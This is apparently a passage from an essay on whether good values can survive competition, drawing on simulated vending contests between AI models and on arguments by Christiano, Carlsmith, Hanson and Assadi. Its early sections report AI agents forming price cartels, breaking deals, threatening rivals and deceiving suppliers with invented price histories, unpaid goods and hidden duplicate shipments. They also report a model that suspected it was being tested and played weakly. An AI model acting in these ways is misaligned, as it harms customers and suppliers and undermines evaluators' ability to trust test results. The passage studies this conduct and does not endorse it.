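Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a later contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which wrote to each other under pseudonyms. According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost them $1.50. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the new price the next day. Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

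Such agreements are fragile because each machine can gain by undercutting the others. If three machines share the sales equally at $2.15, each makes 65 cents a bottle. If one charges a cent less and every customer switches to it, it makes 64 cents a bottle but sells three times as many, which nearly triples its profit. Customers gain from the cheating too, as they did when the cement works fought.

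Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs and broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. It also sold stock to its competitors, offering discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted and threatening a price war if they refused. The management never intervened, whatever the agents reported.

In the next contest, described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three models did not collude, but all of them deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

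| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four arena games. We can't tell whether deception helped it, because no honest agent took part and Sol had also earned the most when it ran a machine alone. Four games are too few to show that newer models no longer collude. The games show that agents will try several kinds of predation without anyone suggesting a particular one.

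### Customers who can't learn, leave or sue

A garage that cheats a customer risks a fine and the loss of her future business, but in most of these experiments the agents had little or nothing to lose. The table compares what changed the agents' behaviour with what their victims could do about it.

| Experiment | What changed the agents | What the victims could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues, charge for length | Selection | Nothing, since they paid for wrong answers |
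| Pilgrim and colleagues, fine for mistakes | Selection | Impose a fine of five times the payment |
| El and Zou | Training on messages that won | Prefer another message, without checking either |
| Ying and colleagues | Rewriting their own instructions | Choose another bidder, without checking either |
| Sakib and colleagues | A threat of elimination | Rely on moderators, who removed 30% of harmful posts |
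| Tian | Another model's rewriting | Buy less |

Bad conduct lost money only in the two experiments with substantial penalties. In one, selection produced accurate agents because mistakes were fined. In the other, which had moderators, the agents that chose the most harmful memes finished last. The evidence that predation is profitable therefore applies mainly to markets where victims can't tell that they are being harmed or can't respond. Dialysis patients and the clients of dishonest financial advisers are in such markets, but these studies don't show how common such markets are, because the researchers chose the penalties.

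The causes also call for different remedies. If selection made agents careless, as in the arithmetic market, programming each agent to be honest wouldn't be enough, because the market would keep copying the cheapest ones. A buyer could fix the problem by checking answers. If training made a model deceptive, its developer could test for false claims and train against them. If agents misbehave because someone has threatened to eliminate them, their owner could leave out the threat, though an owner whose business is failing may not want to leave it out.

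None of the experiments tests the full claim at once. A proper test would put honest and predatory agents in one market, let customers remember past dealings and warn each other, and copy the highest-earning agents in each of many generations. Researchers could then see whether the predators took over, died out or settled at a stable share, and repeat the test with more capable models.

The evidence on capability is mixed. In the meme market, pressure most affected big models such as Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1, but these two also chose the fewest harmful memes in the tournament. El and Zou used models that were small even when their study came out.

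More capable models are also harder to test, because they recognise simulations. When Claude Fable 5.2 ran a simulated vending machine in November 2026, it recalled the paper that describes the test, including how the simulation calculates what customers buy. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were part of the test. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and ranked only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

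An agent that knows it is in a simulation might cheat because nobody real will suffer, or behave well because it expects researchers to be watching. The models in the cartel contest knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. According to Inc. Russia, he thinks that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has yet shown that current models can.

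## Can organisations with other aims copy the maximisers' methods?

Any organisation can use many of the methods that make predatory companies rich. A company that wants to fund medical research could cut the same costs and charge the same hidden fees as a predatory rival, then spend the profit on research. If so, competition would favour certain methods but would not determine how the winners spent their money.

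### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano relied on this idea in his exchange with Critch, and he had set it out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose that people control 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with alien goals control the other 1%. If people can copy whatever those systems do to gain influence, they should keep about 99% of the influence over the future.

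The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second, because an extra mark on the board is never a disadvantage. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

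In real competition, one side can't always copy the other's methods. Christiano points out that people may prefer to work with others who share their values. If 70% of a town's traders belong to one religion and 30% to another, and each group trades only within itself, the majority has more partners to choose from, so the minority gains less from doing the same. He also imagines a parliament with obscure rules that happen to favour one set of values. The other side can't copy manoeuvres that work only for its opponents, though it may be able to set up a different parliament.

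### Growing first and giving later

Suppose three companies each start with $1 million and earn 10% a year. The first reinvests everything. The second gives a tenth of its profit to charity every year, so it grows at 9%. After 50 years its size relative to the first is

(1.09 / 1.10)^50 ≈ 0.63

The third also wants to give to charity, but it reinvests everything for 50 years first.

| | Total given over 50 years | Wealth after 50 years |
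|---|---|---|
| Never gives | nothing | $117.4 million |
| Gives a tenth of its profit each year | $8.2 million | $74.4 million |
| Postpones its giving | nothing | $117.4 million |

The third company keeps pace with the first. It can then give away $43 million at once, over five times as much as the second has given, and still be as large as the second.

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term future, made this argument about space in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start to settle the universe at about the same time, one that wants to fill it with happy lives and one that only wants to expand. He argued that the first could expand almost as fast as the second, then turn to creating happy lives once it had reached the most distant galaxies it could.

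One objection is that any lasting difference in growth, however small, becomes decisive after enough time. Shulman replied that there isn't enough time, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light years are within reach. Instructions to create happy lives later would add very little to a spacecraft's load, and he suggested they might slow it by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind a spacecraft without them, and chance events such as collisions with meteorites would matter far more. The figures are guesses, but they could be wrong by a factor of a million without changing the conclusion much.

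### What waiting costs

A company can carry its instructions almost as cheaply, as a clause in its founding documents. But people who need help in the third year get nothing from a gift in the fiftieth. The company may also change its mind. On average, waiting another year does more good only if

(1 + r) × (1 − d) × (1 − q) > 1

Here r is the yearly return, d is the share of its usefulness that a dollar of help loses if it is delayed by a year, and q is the chance that the company abandons its aim during that year. With a return of 10%, a d of 5% and a q of 4%, the left side is 1.003, so waiting is barely worthwhile. If q rises to 5%, the company should give now.

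If the left side is always above 1, following the formula means waiting forever, and the charity never receives anything. Shulman's civilisation stops when it runs out of new galaxies, but a company has no natural stopping point and has to choose one.

The average also doesn't show how often companies lose their aim. If 100 companies each have a 4% yearly chance of abandoning their aim, only about 13 will still have it after 50 years. The other 87 or so will have grown just as fast, so abandoning the aim won't have put them at a competitive disadvantage. Nearly all of these companies can therefore end up as ordinary profit maximisers even if selection doesn't favour greed.

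AI might make aims last longer. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi points out that AI systems needn't age or die and could use error correction to preserve complicated values, and that people might be able to reset a system whose goals had drifted. This would help only if developers could give the system the right aim to begin with.

A company that postpones its giving also looks just like one that will never give. It therefore loses the recruiting advantage that Frank describes.

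### Contests that leave everyone worse off

In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines when strategy-stealing fails. He assumes that AI systems will eventually do nearly all work better than people can, and that they will do what their owners want. He asks whether owners with good values would still be at a disadvantage.

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two problems. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, as in an arms race. In the second, good values are themselves a handicap.

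A lobbying contest is an example of the first. Two mining companies have $50 million each and compete for mining rights worth $100 million. Each wins a share of the rights equal to its share of the total lobbying spending. If both want to end up as rich as possible, each spends $25 million and gets half the rights, which leaves each with $75 million, including the rights. If they had agreed to the same split without lobbying, each would have $100 million. Both would welcome a binding agreement, and Carlsmith is hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier.

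His grandest example comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a race to settle the stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", which travel to other stars and found new colonies. Nobody owns an empty star system, so whoever arrives first gets it. Colonists want different things, and no authority controls them.

Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony then founds N/A new ones on average. If N/A were greater than 1 at the front of the expansion, some colonists could leave a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until N/A equals 1, when colonists at the front have given up all their surplus for speed and only one seed from each colony survives on average,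 however rich the stars are.

The race also justifies putting enormous resources into each seed. If the danger is constant along the route and one plain seed in a trillion survives the journey, then seeds twice as tough will survive at a rate of one in a million. A colony would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into each tougher seed. Colonists who fall behind inherit the same priorities, so they hurry after the others instead of building a lasting civilisation.

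Hanson doesn't estimate what share of the universe's resources the race would use up, though his title suggests that little would remain. His model predicts that colonists would leave behind anything that takes too long to exploit, possibly including most starlight. His argument also depends on there being many generations of colonists. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with settlement over long distances, which takes few generations and so gives selection less opportunity to act.

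Agreement could prevent this race, but only if it came early enough. The first colonists might prefer to save resources and would have reason to accept limits. After a long period of selection, the colonists at the front would care mainly about staying there and have no reason to agree. In a later paper, Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants treat their surroundings depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

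### When good values are a handicap

Carlsmith's main example of the second problem is the power maximiser, an agent that values growth and resources for their own sake. He mostly calls such agents "locusts", a word he came to regret because it makes them sound like pests. A power maximiser might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else would lose what they were competing for if they did the same.

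Suppose one of the mining companies cares only about how much land it controls, and spends its whole $50 million on lobbyists. The other company does best by spending about $21 million, which wins it 29% of the rights and leaves it with about $59 million in all. It could match its rival and win half the rights, but it would then have no cash left.

A deal may still be possible. The ordinary company could offer its rival 72% of the rights in return for an end to its lobbying, and would end up with $78 million. The deal would avoid the waste but leave the power maximiser with most of the land. The offer fails if the power maximiser enjoys the fight itself, as Carlsmith imagines.

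Carlsmith lists six other ways good values could be a handicap. The first is moral constraints. A rival willing to lie, cheat and steal has more options than an honest company.

The winning strategy may also do harm that defeats the purpose of winning. Suppose the owner of an independent dialysis clinic adopted the chains' methods and gave the extra profit to a children's hospital. More of her patients would probably die, and the donation wouldn't undo that. Similarly, a fish farmer who leaves his filter off to save money for a good cause still pollutes the water.

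The rise of farming may be the largest example. Assadi writes that farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, and so tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were less well fed and had more disease. Hunter-gatherers could copy them only by giving up their own way of life, and those who didn't had to move away or die. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though Assadi thinks most people probably wouldn't have chosen this.

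Good values may also create vulnerabilities. A government that cares about its citizens has to protect their food, air and water, and an enemy can threaten these to get its way. A rival made up entirely of machines has no people to protect. Christiano expects that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but an enemy could still take them hostage.

Trying to keep its values from drifting also puts an organisation at a disadvantage. A founder who insists that every future chief executive share her principles has fewer candidates to choose from than one who hires whoever will make the company the most money. Some values may also be more persuasive than others. A movement that promises its members wealth might recruit faster than one that asks them for sacrifices.

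The last item is lack of caution. Two companies want the same harbour. Either could try to seize it with a reckless scheme that has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of ruining it. The reckless company rates winning at 10 and anything else at 0. The careful company also rates winning at 10, but it rates its rival's victory at 8, because the town would still have a harbour.

| What the careful company does | What it can expect |
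|---|---|
| Waits, so its rival tries the scheme | 70% of 8 = 5.6 |
| Tries the scheme first | 70% of 10 = 7 |
| Gives up its claim | 8 |

So the careful company gives up, even though it has the same money and skills as its rival. It could copy the scheme, but not its rival's indifference to a ruined harbour. Copying guarantees an equal share only when the competitors are dividing a fixed total, and here they could destroy what they both want.

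Carlsmith notes that carelessness is sometimes a mistake rather than a difference in values. A reckless company might regret its scheme if it thought about the consequences, but it would still have the harbour if the scheme worked.

### Limiting the competition

Where agreement can't help, Carlsmith's remedy is to limit the competition itself. This could mean forbidding anyone to create power maximisers, or limiting how far they can grow. He also mentions limits on reproduction, technological progress, military power and the settlement of space. A rule that makes every fish farm run a filter restricts only what competitors may do, but some of Carlsmith's limits would also restrict who may compete.

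Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future:

- a world government that bans profitable but unwanted practices;
- strong cooperation between separate powers;
- a large advantage for defenders, so that each community can ignore what its rivals do.

Without a world government, cooperation or a defensive advantage, Assadi finds it hard to see how people could choose their own future. For example, someone might give a world government a 60% chance of forming, cooperation a 50% chance if it doesn't, and a defensive advantage a 50% chance if cooperation fails too. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. If Assadi is right, the chance that competition decides the future is at least that high.

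The law gives ordinary companies something like a defensive advantage. If a family firm stops growing, a larger rival can't seize its factory. The firm can still lose its customers, but with no debts and a loyal clientele it can last a long time without growing. In space, settlers who could defend a star system with few resources would likewise keep it however fast others expanded. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident some people are that defenders would have the advantage there.

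He finds his own remedy frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Whoever had the power to stop dangerous competitors from arising could also crush harmless ones. People who support such control tend to imagine an ideal version, but they might get a tyranny or an incompetent bureaucracy. Even a well-meaning authority might behave like an old guild, keeping out newcomers and their ideas until people stopped learning or experimenting.

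Such mistakes could be hard to undo. William MacAskill's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (Forethought, 2025) lists institutions enforced by advanced AI and a global concentration of power among developments that could have extremely lasting effects. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier MacAskill book, Hanson describes two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid dissent, or competition could continue until the "fittest" values were the most common. Carlsmith's remedy guards against the competitive outcome but risks bringing about the takeover.

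Suppressing competition between companies may not work, because people also compete within organisations. Government officials would still compete for promotion, like the managers in *Moral Mazes*, and the most ambitious might end up in charge of the controls. Assadi also warns that trying to stop competition from eroding values may be futile or create other risks.

Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, at least from power maximisers. The case for drastic limits is weaker in today's markets, where ordinary laws can address many of the handicaps on his list. For instance, fines make cheating less profitable for a company's rivals, and safety rules can stop a reckless company from taking risks with the harbour.

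### How strong are the rivals?

Carlsmith admits that he makes the problem harder by choosing the rival from all possible value systems. A real competitor may have handicaps too. Most companies have shareholders who want dividends and managers who want holidays, and both slow growth much as charitable giving does. Few existing companies are close to being pure power maximisers. But he also sees a steady pressure in that direction, because an agent that comes to value money or power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that don't.

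Good values can also help an organisation compete, as Frank argues, by earning trust and attracting recruits. One of Carlsmith's listeners made the broader point that markets reward companies for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to people in proportion to their wealth. If machines without feelings owned nearly everything, companies could prosper by selling them staples and paper clips.

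There is also no single ranking of competitiveness. A shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land. Strategies can also beat each other in a circle, as the trusting traders, cheats and checkers do. So there may be no set of values that wins everywhere, though this doesn't guarantee that good values will win in any particular environment.

Carlsmith considers a hundred years too short a test of which political systems compete best, so the recent success of liberal democracies may be less reassuring than it seems. Assadi adds that technology has been changing too quickly for selection to be complete. If technological progress eventually slows, practices that are widespread today despite being a competitive disadvantage may have time to disappear.

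Even a world of power maximisers might keep some of what people value. The maximisers would have to be highly intelligent to build spacecraft and outwit each other, so they would keep learning. If any mind that can represent itself and its surroundings is conscious, they would be conscious too. Bostrom feared an economy with nobody left to enjoy it. Consciousness is not understood well enough to settle the matter. The world might also be as varied as an ecosystem, with new strategies constantly replacing old ones.

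Carlsmith is less hopeful about beauty, since missiles are efficient but not especially beautiful. He expects some cooperation, because it is often useful, but little kindness to the weak, who have nothing to offer in return.
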